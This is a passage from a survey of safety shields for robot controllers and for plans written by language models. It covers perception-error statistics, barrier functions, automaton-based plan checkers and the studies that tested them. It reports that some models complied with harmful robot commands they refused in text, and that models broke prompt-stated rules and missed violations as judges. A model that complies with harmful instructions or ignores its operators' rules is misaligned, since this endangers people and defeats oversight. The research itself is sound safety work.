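Ravichandran and colleagues partly make up for this by generating new rules when the graph changes. In one test, they told a real robot to find a person and collide with them. The graph contained no people at first, so the program had no rule about them and let the robot explore. Once the robot found a person, the program added a rule that stopped it from driving to that person's location. A pan that heats up is harder to handle because it remains the same object in the same place, so the graph changes only if it records temperatures.

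### How often do vision-language models get it wrong?

Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025), in *ViPlan*, measured how accurately vision-language models evaluate household predicates. In their simulated home, a planning program asks yes-or-no questions before and after every action to check that the action is possible and has worked. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave the following shares of correct answers:

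| Predicate | Simple tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding | 86% | 95% | 98% |
| On top of | 84% | 94% | 94% |
| Inside | 67% | 94% | 88% |
| Next to | 52% | 64% | 73% |
| Open | 59% | 53% | 53% |
| Reachable | 49% | 42% | 63% |

The model was barely better than chance (50%) at telling whether something was open. Newer models may do better. But the test was easier than a real home, because the program checked only things in view and the simulator helped supply the other information.

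An episode can require up to 120 answers, and one wrong answer can make the task fail. When five open models labelled the scene for the planner, it completed 5% of the household tasks on average. The same models completed 34% when they chose the actions themselves. In a world of coloured blocks, where everything is visible, the planner completed 46% of the tasks using the models' labels, compared with 9% when the models chose the actions.

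These accuracy figures combine two kinds of error that affect a shield differently. Mistaking a lit burner for a cold one is dangerous, while the opposite mistake only blocks some actions. Anyone choosing a labelling function for a shield would need the two error rates separately.

Even a low miss rate adds up. If a labelling function misses a hazard in 2% of checks and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 50 checks is

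1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

If errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss over 120 checks is 91%. Real errors are rarely independent, since a camera that can't see the knob from one spot will probably fail in every image taken there. This correlation makes a miss less likely to happen at all, but a miss that does happen can last for many steps.

Repeating a question to a model helps less when its errors are not independent. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) puts each question to the model in five different wordings and takes the majority answer. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But all five questions are about the same image, so a knob hidden from view can make all five answers wrong. The method therefore also asks the model whether the view is good enough and picks a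 new viewpoint if it isn't, which helps only if the model can tell when its view is poor.

### Unknown, late and missing labels

Classical planning programs treat a proposition as false unless it is listed as true. This is dangerous for a shield, because a stove that the robot can't see would count as off. Three-valued labelling adds the value "unknown".

To decide when a value is unknown, an engineer can measure the labelling function's errors on examples with known answers. Suppose its distance estimates are within 0.4 metres of the truth in 95% of these examples. An estimate of 2 metres then supports the claim that no child is within 1.5 metres, but an estimate of 1.7 metres leaves the claim unknown. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of calibration to put guaranteed bounds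 on margins estimated from images. For rules that look back over a long period, storing estimates of the present values gave loose bounds. A network that directly estimated the margins of the rule's time-dependent parts gave bounds up to four times tighter.

A cautious shield replaces "unknown" with whichever value makes the rule harder to keep. For the kitchen rule G(stove_on → in_kitchen), it treats an unseen stove as on. If the knob is hidden in 10% of images, the shield keeps the robot in the kitchen each time, even though the stove is usually off. If the robot is in the hall when it can no longer see the stove, the shield has to treat the rule as already broken.

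For some rules, neither value of an uncertain condition is always the cautious choice. The other version of the kitchen rule, G((in_kitchen ∧ stove_on) → X(in_kitchen ∨ ¬stove_on)), has in_kitchen on both sides of the implication. Suppose the robot was in the kitchen with the stove on and now stands in the doorway. Treating it as outside is stricter for the step it has just taken, but treating it as inside is stricter for the next step, so the shield has to consider both possibilities.

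Labels can also arrive late. Suppose the robot takes half a second to process an image, and it is driving at 1 metre per second towards a child who is running towards it at 2 metres per second. The gap shrinks by 1.5 metres before the label changes, so with a threshold of 1.5 metres the robot would register the child at the moment of impact. An engineer can raise the threshold to 3 metres, or have the shield consider every state the world could have reached since the camera took the picture, but either change will make the shield block more actions.

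An object missing from the vocabulary is harder to guard against, because the labelling function may not report that anything is unknown. If it classifies a knife as a "metal object", is_grabbed(knife) stays false while the robot carries the knife, and the shield doesn't enforce a rule against picking up knives. In the simulated laboratory of *BioVLN* (2026), GPT-4o recognised the instruments in only 13.3% of the views and called a refrigerator a "gray rectangle". This was largely because the simulator's surfaces were plain, and real appliances should be easier to recognise.

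*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines propositions with reference images instead of names. A neural network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and a proposition is true if this list is close enough to that of its reference image. The paper reports strong agreement with the true states in several manipulation tasks. Someone still has to supply a reference image of each hazard and set the threshold for a match.

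### Keeping track of every possible state

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, build shields for agents that can't observe everything. The shield keeps a set B of all the states the robot might be in. After action a and observation z, the new set is

B′ = {s′ | some s in B can lead to s′ under a, and s′ can produce z}.

The shield allows an action only if every set of states that could result is winning, meaning that a single strategy is safe for all the states in the set. A set may not be winning even if each state in it has its own safe strategy, because those strategies may require different actions.

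In the earlier kitchen example, the knob could fail at most twice in a row when the robot turned the stove off. Suppose the robot has turned the stove on, has 5 units of charge left, and can't see the knob. After one attempt to turn the stove off, it has 4 units, and the stove is either off or still on after one failure. The shield requires a second attempt and then a third, which is certain to work if the first two failed. The robot now has 2 units and knows the stove is off, so it can leave and reach the charger with 1. If it could see the knob, it would usually leave after one attempt and arrive with 3. A shield that didn't remember the attempts and treated an unseen stove as on at every step would never let the robot leave.

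Building the shield requires knowing which transitions and observations are possible, but not how likely they are. If the rule only forbids certain states, the model may include transitions that can't actually happen. If the shield must also keep a goal reachable, the model's transitions have to match the real ones exactly, because an extra transition might add a path to the goal that doesn't exist in the real system.

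The number of possible sets grows exponentially, and 20 states already have more than a million non-empty sets. Carr and colleagues used a logic solver to search them and computed each of their shields within a few minutes. They tested the shields on six small grid worlds, in which agents had to avoid traps or moving robots, catch an opponent, manage fuel or collect rocks. For REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm, they counted the violations over 5,000 episodes and averaged them across the six worlds:

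| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

The zeros are consistent with the proof. The third row confirms that an agent trained with a shield can't be relied on to stay safe once the shield is removed, although phasing the shield out gradually prevented most of the violations. Without a shield, giving the agent the set of possible states helped it learn but did not make it safe.

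In the Evade world, an agent has to reach a door without being caught by a faster robot. It sees only nearby cells but can scan the whole grid instead of moving. In one run, the shield blocked two directions because the robot might have been there, and the agent scanned to narrow down where the robot could be. The shield barely improved learning in Evade, because the actions it blocked rarely led to a collision.

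### When any label might be wrong

A shield that tracks every possible state works badly if the camera can mistake almost any state for another, because even very unlikely states still count as possible. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) found that this kind of shield blocked almost every run from the first step in TaxiNet, a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to follow a runway's centre line.

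The method therefore uses probabilities. It uses labelled images to estimate a range for how often each true state produces each label. At runtime, it computes a range for the probability of each state and allows an action only if the chance that the action is safe is at least β throughout those ranges.

Their worked example can be put in kitchen terms. Suppose the probability that the stove is off is between 0.4 and 0.6. The camera reports "off" with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 if the stove is off, and 0.2 to 0.4 if it is on. After one report of "off", the lowest probability that the stove is off is

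(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the highest is about 0.87. If leaving the kitchen is safe only with the stove off, the shield allows it at β = 0.5 but not at β = 0.6.

They compared several shields on TaxiNet and on Obstacle, a grid world with 50 states and only three different observations. A run failed if it became unsafe, and was stuck if the shield blocked every action. With each shield set to minimise failures, the results were:

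| Shield based on | TaxiNet: failed | TaxiNet: stuck | Obstacle: failed | Obstacle: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1–2% | 98–99% |
| Set of all possible states | almost none | almost all | 1–2% | 98–99% |
| One estimated probability per state | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| Range of probabilities per state | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

Using ranges reduced failures in both worlds, but on Obstacle it also cut the share of runs that stayed safe without getting stuck from 32% to 14%. The method was too slow for the two larger test problems. Its guarantee also weakens quickly over time. With β = 0.95 and no other source of risk, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

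*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used sets as cautious labels, each containing the true state with a chosen probability. On TaxiNet with different perception data, this shield had a 12.5% failure rate when set to minimise failures, but 85.5% of runs got stuck. On the same data, the shield with probability ranges had a 32% failure rate, and 46% of runs got stuck. The guarantee for the sets can also fail if the robot visits a different mix of states from the one in the calibration data.

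All the shields that could be computed did well on CartPole, a balancing task in which each observation almost identifies the true state. Between 97% and 99% of runs were safe, and with the best settings none got stuck. A household robot may therefore benefit more from a stove that reports its own setting than from a more elaborate method of reasoning about camera images.

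## How well do shields work for learned robot controllers?

Researchers have mostly tested shields in grid worlds and computer games. Shields have also prevented nearly all violations in robot simulations, but there is much less evidence from physical robots. In their 2025 review, Könighofer and colleagues note that shielding has only recently reached robotics and autonomous driving, and call this work "first steps" towards real-world use. One reason is that building a suitable abstraction takes considerable expertise, according to Pranger and Könighofer (2026), who still describe shielding as a "widely studied theoretical approach". Another is that shields usually assume known dynamics, a requirement that Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues describe as "seldom met in practice" in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

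Four studies illustrate what shields can do for robots. In *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*, Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019) taught two robot arms to grill and serve hot dogs. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) simulated an arm working next to a person. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) simulated robots navigating around obstacles. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) simulated a robot that must keep returning to a moving charger.

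| Task | Robot | Rule | Model behind the shield | Violations with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot dogs | Two arms, simulated and real | Stay in the work area, avoid the grill, follow the recipe's order | Linear equations for the gripper's motion | None during training |
| Arm near a person | Six-joint arm, simulated | Stand still before anybody can touch the arm | Space that the arm and the person can reach | None |
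| Navigation | Two simple mobile robots, simulated | Don't move into a detected obstacle | Sensor distances and step lengths | None in the simulation that measured them |
| Recharging | Point that moves in any direction, simulated | Reach a charger before each deadline | Top speeds and largest disturbance | 0.44% and 4.8%, mostly late arrivals |

All four shields are post-posed, and none uses a grid of cells like the staircase shield does. The shield for the robot arm near a person uses no temporal logic. Only the hot-dog study ran its policies on physical robots, so "first steps" seems a fair description.

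### Continuous actions

A learned arm controller doesn't choose from a short list of actions. It outputs numbers, such as how far to move the gripper in each direction, so a shield can't simply look up the allowed actions in a table. Li and colleagues instead use a control barrier function, a formula h(s) that is positive when state s is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. Every step must satisfy

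h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − α) · h(sₜ),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose h is the gripper's distance from the hot grill and α is 0.25. A gripper 40 centimetres away may then come no closer than 30 centimetres in the next step and 22.5 in the step after that. It can approach the grill but never touch it. If the learner proposes a faster approach, an optimisation program computes the smallest correction that satisfies the inequality.

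The researchers write the recipe and the safety rules in a version of LTL for finite traces whose propositions can be statements about numbers. A program turns the formula into an automaton, which has 22 states for the cooking task. The learner earns reward for getting closer to the next stage of the recipe, while the barrier functions keep it out of the error state. The constraints therefore change as the task progresses. If a robot must visit regions A, B and C in that order without returning to any of them, the barrier functions at first block B and C. Once the robot has visited A, they block A and C.

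All training took place in a simulator. With barrier functions, h stayed above zero throughout. Without them, the learners broke the safety rules during training, although a penalty made the violations less severe over time. Li and colleagues then ran each trained policy 30 times with the plates and ketchup in random positions. Policies trained with barrier functions completed the task noticeably more often. Because a violation ended the episode, learners with barrier functions got more practice from each episode. They also didn't have to learn to avoid the grill themselves.

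The same policies then controlled a real Jaco arm to cook and a real Baxter robot to serve. They needed no further training because they only planned the gripper's path and left the joints to the robot's own software. The barrier functions also apply to this path, so they don't by themselves keep the arm's elbow off the grill, and they protect the gripper only if the arm follows the path closely. A motion-capture system tracked most of the objects, so the robots avoided most of the perception problems they would have in a home. The demonstration is good evidence that the policies transfer to real arms, but the comparison of violations with and without barrier functions comes from the simulator.

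Barrier functions can also enforce deadlines. In the first test by Yüksel and colleagues, the rule in signal temporal logic is

G[0,210] F[0,90] (charger₁ ∨ charger₂).

Each episode lasts 300 time steps, and the robot must reach one of two moving chargers at least once in every window of 90 steps. The barrier function measures the time to spare, assuming that the charger drives away at top speed and a disturbance slows the robot throughout the trip. For example, if the robot is 10 metres from the charger with 60 seconds left, and the charger moves at up to 0.1 metres per second, the charger could be 16 metres away by the deadline. If the robot drives at 0.5 metres per second and the disturbance can slow it by up to 0.1, the trip takes at most 40 seconds. The robot then has 20 seconds to spare for its own task.

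The robot kept this rule 99.56% of the time during training. It kept a harder rule, which added timed stays at two randomly moving targets, 95.2% of the time. In most failures, the robot couldn't move fast enough to satisfy the constraint, so the program relaxed it and the robot arrived slightly late. Yüksel and colleagues prove a limit on the delay, which depends on how far the program relaxed the constraint. A short delay may be harmless, but it may also mean that the robot's battery runs out before it reaches the charger. Both rules also reduced the reward, because the robot had to keep leaving the area where it earned points.

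### Stopping before somebody reaches the arm

A shield on a real robot also has to react fast enough. In Thumm and Althoff's simulation, a robot arm on a table must reach a target position while a person walks up and works with a wrench. The learner sets a new intermediate goal every 200 milliseconds. The shield's model assumes, following an industrial standard, that no part of the person moves faster than 2 metres per second. A hand could therefore move 40 centimetres between goals, so the shield checks the motion every 4 milliseconds, during which the hand can move at most 8 millimetres.

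At each check, the program plans the next short piece of the motion and a braking manoeuvre to follow it. It then computes the space the arm would occupy until it stands still and the space the person could reach by then. If the two don't overlap, the arm carries out the next piece. Otherwise it performs the braking manoeuvre the program approved one step earlier. The arm starts at rest and always has an approved way to stop, so by induction it stays safe for as long as it runs.

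Checks took 0.5 milliseconds on average. On a real robot the slowest check matters more, because every check must finish within 4 milliseconds.

Each agent trained for 6,000 episodes. When the target positions were random, the unshielded agent hit the person in about 20% of episodes. The shielded agent never hit the person while moving, and both agents reached the target about 65% of the time. In a second experiment, the person blocked the shortest path. The unshielded agent was still colliding in about 25% of episodes late in training and never learned to reach the target, whereas the shielded agent learned to go around the person.

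In the first experiment, another 10% of the shielded agent's episodes ended when the person walked into the stationary arm. The standard permits this kind of contact, but a household arm might be holding a knife or a hot pan. The abrupt emergency stop protects the person's hand but could spill a pan of hot soup. For this stop, the program raises the limit on each joint's acceleration from 2 to 10 radians per second squared, so a joint at top speed stops in a little over 0.2 seconds instead of more than a second. It also raises the limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, from 15 to 400 radians per second cubed. A gentler stop would take longer, so the arm would have to start braking while the person was further away.

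Adding a rule that limits jerk requires the shield to store the last three positions instead of the two it needs for acceleration. Cano and colleagues reduce the computation with an algorithm that handles the speed limit first, then acceleration, then jerk. After each stage, it discards the sequences of positions it has found unsafe.

Thumm and Althoff left tests on a real arm for future work. Their proof assumes the arm follows its planned path exactly and sensors locate the person's joints within a known error. On a real arm, every 50 milliseconds of camera delay would add 10 centimetres to the distance a hand could travel.

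### Running the shield only where the network may fail

Checking every action takes time, even when few actions need changing. Corsi and colleagues measured the extra time in Particle World, a simulation in which a small robot with four distance sensors moves towards a target. The robot must never take a step longer than the distance to the nearest obstacle in that direction. They gave the shield 1,000 LTL formulas. It changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, but running it at every step multiplied the computing time by 31 to 40.

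Verification-guided shielding reduces this cost by running the shield only on inputs for which the policy might choose an unsafe action. To find those inputs, it uses a verifier, a program that can prove a statement about a neural network for every input in a region. The verifier looks for an input x such that

P(x) ∧ Q(N(x)),

where P describes the region, N is the network and Q describes a forbidden output. If no such input exists, the network is safe everywhere in the region. The method has four steps:

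1. A fast program splits the space of possible inputs into regions and uses samples to estimate which ones are safe.
2. The verifier checks every region that appears safe. If it finds an input that leads to a forbidden action, it marks the region as unsafe.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions, of which Particle World had about 60,000, into a smaller number of larger ones. These may include some safe inputs, which only makes the shield run more often.
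4. While the robot is moving, a program checks whether the current input lies in an unsafe region, and runs the shield only if it does.

Corsi and colleagues tested five policies in Particle World and five in Mapless Navigation, in which a simulated robot crosses an unknown area using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The ranges below cover the five policies in each simulation, and the computing times are multiples of the time without a shield:

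| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Steps on which the shield ran | 29–45% | 1–62% |
| Computing time, shield always on | 31–40 times | 4.4–4.8 times |
| Computing time, verification-guided shield | 13–22 times | 1.5–3.6 times |
| Time saved | 41–65% | 21–71% |

The speedup is substantial, but whether a robot needs it depends on the absolute time per decision. These networks are tiny, with two hidden layers of 16 or 32 neurons. If such a network takes 0.05 milliseconds per decision, a shield that multiplies this by 40 still finishes in 2 milliseconds, fast enough for the 4-millisecond cycle of the arm near a person. With a faster control loop or a slower computer, the shield might be usable only with the speedup.

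In Particle World, the verifier took about two hours per policy on a computer cluster. It would have to run again whenever the network changed, so the method suits finished policies better than ones still learning.

The guarantee is also weaker in places than the method's description suggests. For Mapless Navigation, Corsi and colleagues skipped the verifier to save time and relied on the estimates from samples. They also typically counted a wrong action as a violation only if the network preferred it by a certain margin, so a region could pass the check even if the network narrowly preferred a wrong action somewhere in it. The lidar's seven beams are 30 degrees apart, which leaves a gap of about 50 centimetres between neighbouring beams one metre from the robot, wide enough for a child's leg. The researchers acknowledge that their rules can't prevent collisions with obstacles the sensor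 misses.

### Training in simulation or on the robot

Most of these policies learned in a simulator with the shield in place, but the navigation policies received their shield only after training. Either way, an engineer who trains in simulation needs two models, one for the simulator and one for the shield. If the simulator is inaccurate, the policy may perform badly on the real robot and propose more unsafe actions, but a correct shield will still block them. An error in the shield's model can cause an accident even if the simulator is accurate.

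Training on the real robot avoids the gap between simulator and reality, but the shield then has to protect people from an untrained policy. Thumm and Althoff's training procedure starts with 5,000 random actions. At 200 milliseconds each, these would take about 17 minutes on a real arm. The full training of up to 600,000 actions would take up to 33 hours, whereas their simulation ran about five times faster than real time.

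A real robot also has to recharge and return to its starting position between episodes. Yüksel and colleagues designed their method so that a robot can keep learning without somebody carrying it to the charger, but so far they have shown this only in simulation.

The shield's model may also need data from the robot. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute a shield from sampled transitions and make it robust by allowing for the worst plausible probabilities. In their experiments, the shielded agents stayed safe and earned more reward as the number of samples grew. On a physical robot, someone first has to collect those samples safely.

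### How much do clean trials prove?

Hardware trials are slow, so robot experiments often have few of them. If the true probability of a violation is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

| Trials without a violation | Highest plausible violation rate |
|---|---|
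| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A robot that completes 20 trials without touching anybody could still have a true violation rate as high as about 14%. A single violation in 20 trials would raise that upper limit to about 22%.

Random trials can miss unsafe behavior, as the policies in Particle World show. Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents and chose the five that performed best. Without a shield, none of the five collided in 100 random trials, yet the verifier found inputs for which each would move into an obstacle. In a separate measurement, also without a shield, their collision rates were between 0.21% and 0.62%. If these are rates per trial, a policy with a rate of 0.33% has a 72% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision, so the two measurements are compatible and 100 trials were too few to reveal the problem.

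The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble later use. The 6,000 episodes with the simulated arm would put the limit at 0.05%, but the person in them always repeats the same recorded movement, with small changes in position and timing. The episodes don't cover other movements, such as a toddler reaching across the table. The simulated arm and person also behave as the proof assumes, so the lack of collisions mainly confirms that the program works as intended. Trials on a real robot can test those assumptions, but only if the shield has to intervene. If it never does, 20 clean trials are evidence only about the policy.

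An engineer would need about 3,000 tasks without a violation, or 500 hours at ten minutes each, to show with 95% confidence that a household robot breaks a rule in fewer than one in a thousand tasks. Testing the shield's assumptions one at a time is often quicker. If the robot stops within the modelled distance in each of 300 independent braking tests on the floors where it will work, the engineer can be equally confident that it would overshoot at most 1% of the time. Similar tests can check how closely the arm follows its path and how late the camera images arrive.

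## How are plans written by language models checked against rules?

Given the instruction "put the groceries away", a language model can write a plan such as "walk to the kitchen, open the fridge, grab the milk", and the robot carries out each step with its existing skills. A separate program can check the plan against written rules before the robot moves. This check is useful because language models do not reliably refuse harmful instructions when they control a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) found that seven leading models refused 73% of the harmful requests in the RoboHarm benchmark when they answered in text, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. On a physical robot, six of the models refused in 18% of the 612 trials in which they steered the grippers. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the robot.

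### The medicine in the box

Checking each step of a plan on its own would miss some hazards. In *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) describe a plan for serving coffee in which the robot throws away a box with medicine inside. Throwing away a box is usually harmless, and this step is dangerous only because of the box's contents, which depend on earlier events.

A rule against throwing away medicine, G ¬discard(medicine), wouldn't help if the plan only ever says "discard the box". If the robot put the medicine in the box itself, this rule covers the case:

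G(put_in(medicine, box) → (¬discard(box) W take_out(medicine, box)))

For example, a rule can forbid the robot from discarding a box after putting medicine in it, until it has taken the medicine out. The rule's automaton has one state for a box with medicine and another for a box without, so it tracks whether the medicine is inside even after the lid closes and blocks the camera's view. If a person put the medicine in the box, the plan contains no step for putting it there, so the rule needs a label for the box's contents.

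PROTEA has a language model judge the plan instead of using formulas. Nobody has to write the rules beforehand, but the judge can be wrong and offers no guarantee.

### How the Safety Chip works

The Safety Chip, which Yang and colleagues built in 2023, checks plans with an automaton. It works with a planner that proposes one action at a time:

1. A person writes the rules in English. A language model translates each one into an LTL formula, and an expert checks the result.
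2. A program joins the formulas with "and" and converts them into a single automaton. Its accepting states are those in which the robot could stop with every rule satisfied.
3. The planner proposes an action, such as "walk to bathroom".
4. The program works out how the action would change the propositions and advances the automaton accordingly, a step called progression. It allows the action if a path still leads from the new state to an accepting state. If the planner proposes to stop, the automaton must already be in an accepting state.
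5. If the action fails this test, the program prunes it, which means that the robot never carries it out.
6. A language model receives the rules, the rejected action and the changes in the propositions, and writes an explanation of the violation.
7. The program adds the explanation to the planner's prompt as an error message, and the planner proposes another action.

The last step is to reprompt the planner, which would probably propose the forbidden action again if its prompt stayed the same. The automaton alone determines which actions are allowed. The language model only explains the decision, so a bad explanation can waste time but can't let a forbidden action through.

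Yang and colleagues give a long example in which Spot, the four-legged robot, has to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten rules. One of them is "don't go to bedside table before going to bookshelf", or

¬agent_at(bedside_table) W agent_at(book_shelf).

The book is on the bedside table, so the planner initially proposes walking there. The program rejects this step, and given the error message, the planner sends the robot to the bookshelf first. The program also rejects the robot's next step, grabbing the book, because another rule requires the coffee machine to be on before the robot picks up the book. The planner adds a detour to the coffee machine, delivers the book and proposes to stop.

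Stopping is not yet allowed, because two rules require further errands once the book is on the shelf. One of these rules is

G(is_on(book, book_shelf) → F agent_at(television)).

This is a liveness property, but because a plan has an end, the Safety Chip can treat any unmet requirement as a violation when the planner proposes to stop. After the robot has moved the mail to the office table and visited the television, the Safety Chip rejects another attempt to stop because the robot has been in the hallway and must therefore visit a statue. These unusual household rules test whether a planner can keep track of many conditions at once.

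### Results in simulated homes and on Spot

Yang and colleagues first tested the Safety Chip on 20 tasks in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities, with one to five rules per task. In one set of tests, the rules covered only the order in which the robot visited four rooms. In the other, they also covered objects, as in "You must close the fridge if you have ever opened it." GPT-4 generated the plans. On the robot Spot, they used two tasks with up to ten rules and ran each task twice. They also tested Code as Policies, a method in which the language model writes a program for the task.

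| Planner | Rooms: success | Rooms: safe | Objects: success | Objects: safe | Spot: success | Spot: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% | – | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% | 98% | 34% |
| Rules in the prompt, reworded by experts | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% | – | – |
| Code as Policies | – | – | – | – | 53% | 55% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% | – | – |
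| Safety Chip, expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

Putting the rules in the prompt helped, but GPT-4 still broke at least one of them in over 40% of the room tests. More precise wording barely changed this, so ambiguous English was not the main cause. The number of rules mattered more. On Spot, the planner with rules in its prompt had a safety rate of 75% with fewer than five rules and 0% with more than five. For Code as Policies, the rate fell from 70% to 40%.

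Without expert checking, translation errors made the Safety Chip both less safe and less useful, because a wrong formula can permit a forbidden action or block one that the task needs. With checked formulas, the 100% safety rate is expected, because a run counted as unsafe if it entered an invalid state of the automaton, and the program blocks every action that would lead to one. The 98% success rate is more informative, since it shows that GPT-4 could nearly always find another way to finish the task after a rejection.

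The researchers also ran three tests on Spot in which the task contradicted the rules. The other two planners tried to complete the task anyway and broke the rules. The Safety Chip detected the contradiction and aborted the task without entering an unsafe state.

### Do newer models follow rules in the prompt?

Newer models do much better than GPT-4, though the tests differ too much for an exact comparison. In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models LTL rules in the prompt and asked them to plan 91 long VirtualHome tasks. A formal checker found that 89.9% of GPT-5.5's valid plans and 91.9% of Claude Opus 4.7's were safe. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 96.5%, whereas some small open models stayed below 10%.

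Safe plans did not always lead to safe behaviour. In AI2-THOR, a simulator with more detailed physics, Zhan and colleagues had the models choose the individual actions as well. GPT-5.5 was safe in 67.3% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 55.0%, and they were both safe and successful in 51.7% and 41.2% respectively. The tasks were also different, so the drop has more than one cause, but the researchers attribute much of it to details missing from the plan, such as coordinates that send the robot along an unsafe path. A plan can correctly include the step "put the phone on the counter" while the robot sets the phone down where water can reach it. Preventing this requires checking the robot's motion as well as the plan, for example with barrier functions like those used for the hot-dog robots.

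Software agents also break rules stated in their prompts. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) put company policies in the prompts of models that handle airline bookings, shop orders and files. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all the rules in 82% of the airline tasks, 88% of the shop tasks and 56% of the longer file and document tasks. *SafeMind* (2025) found that somewhat older models, including GPT-4o, followed explicit constraints better than they handled other kinds of risk. Stating a rule in the prompt is therefore worth doing, but a household would not accept a robot that breaks a stove rule in one plan out of ten.

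Reprompting still helps newer models. Zhan and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.7 revise its behaviour up to three times, with feedback from either the formal checker or a second Claude Opus 4.7 acting as a judge. Task success rose by 11 to 12 percentage points with either kind of feedback. The share of safe runs rose by 10.8 points with the formal checker but only 5.2 with the judge. The formal checker had an advantage because the same kind of formal rules defined what counted as safe. The judge was also poor at finding violations. It labelled 95% of safe runs correctly but misjudged nearly 83% of unsafe ones, either calling them safe or identifying the wrong part as unsafe.

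One test task was to heat food in a microwave that already had a metal spoon inside. The planner given the judge's feedback left the spoon there in all three rounds, while the planner given the formal feedback took it out in the second round. The researchers also ran a safe and an unsafe plan for a similar task on a real robot arm, with an aluminium can instead of the spoon. The unsafe plan broke the same rule on the arm as in the simulator.

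### Letting a model propose rules

A planner can also waste time without doing anything dangerous, for example by picking up objects it has already put away. *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) uses the same kind of automaton to prevent this. Experts write the safety rules, and a language model called the critic proposes further rules for efficiency.

While the robot works, a program checks each proposed action against all the rules and asks for another if one of them forbids it. Later, the critic reads the record of the whole run and proposes new rules of the form

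G(condition → X permitted or forbidden action).

If the robot failed to soak a rag because the tap was off, the critic might propose G(¬tap_on → X ¬soak_rag). The critic also looks for needless repetition and revises rules that together left the planner with no possible action. Its rules may use only conditions that occurred in the recorded run.

The researchers tested this on 100 simulated household tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the planner and o3-mini as the critic. The planner completed 47% of the tasks alone and 72% with the critic's rules. Some of the gain may come from extra attempts, because the critic studied failed tasks and proposed rules for them in up to two rounds. In the video game Minecraft, the planner had to mine a diamond, which requires first making a series of tools. It succeeded in four of five runs without the critic, using 45.5 actions on average, and in all five with it,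 using 35.8. The share of actions that failed fell from 23% to 4.5%.

These results concern efficiency and competence more than safety. The experiments used no expert safety rules. The critic generated all the rules except a hand-written filter for feasible actions in one of the Minecraft planners. Failed actions in Minecraft are usually harmless mistakes, such as trying to mine with the wrong tool.

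The method also deletes a rule that blocks the planner too often. This makes sense for an efficiency rule, which may have been a bad guess, but it would be a mistake for a safety rule, which is meant to stop a planner that keeps trying to, for example, leave a lit stove. A system that combines the two kinds of rules should exempt the experts' safety rules from deletion.

The available propositions limit what the critic can express. Suppose the task is to put four plates into four boxes, one in each. If every plate has its own proposition, a rule about the finished state has to cover all 24 correct arrangements. The researchers found that such limits were the most common cause of failure in the household tasks.

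### Checks that learn what is dangerous

All these automata depend on a person or a model having written the right rule. A learned checker can flag a hazard that no rule covers. *PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trained a small vision-language model to read a complete plan together with an image of the scene. In one example, a plan turns on a burner and then puts napkins beside the stove. Neither step looks dangerous in the original scene, where the burner is still off, so a checker that considers one step at a time would accept both.

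On 1,992 test plans that experts had reviewed, the model judged about 87% correctly. That is accurate enough for a warning but not for a final safety check. If the household already has the rule G(burner_on → ¬next_to(napkins, stove)), an automaton will catch this plan every time, as long as the labels are right.

Screening only the wording of an instruction is less reliable. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), text filters often missed instructions whose harm was only implied. In up to 95% of harmful runs of this kind, the robot completed the task without any warning.

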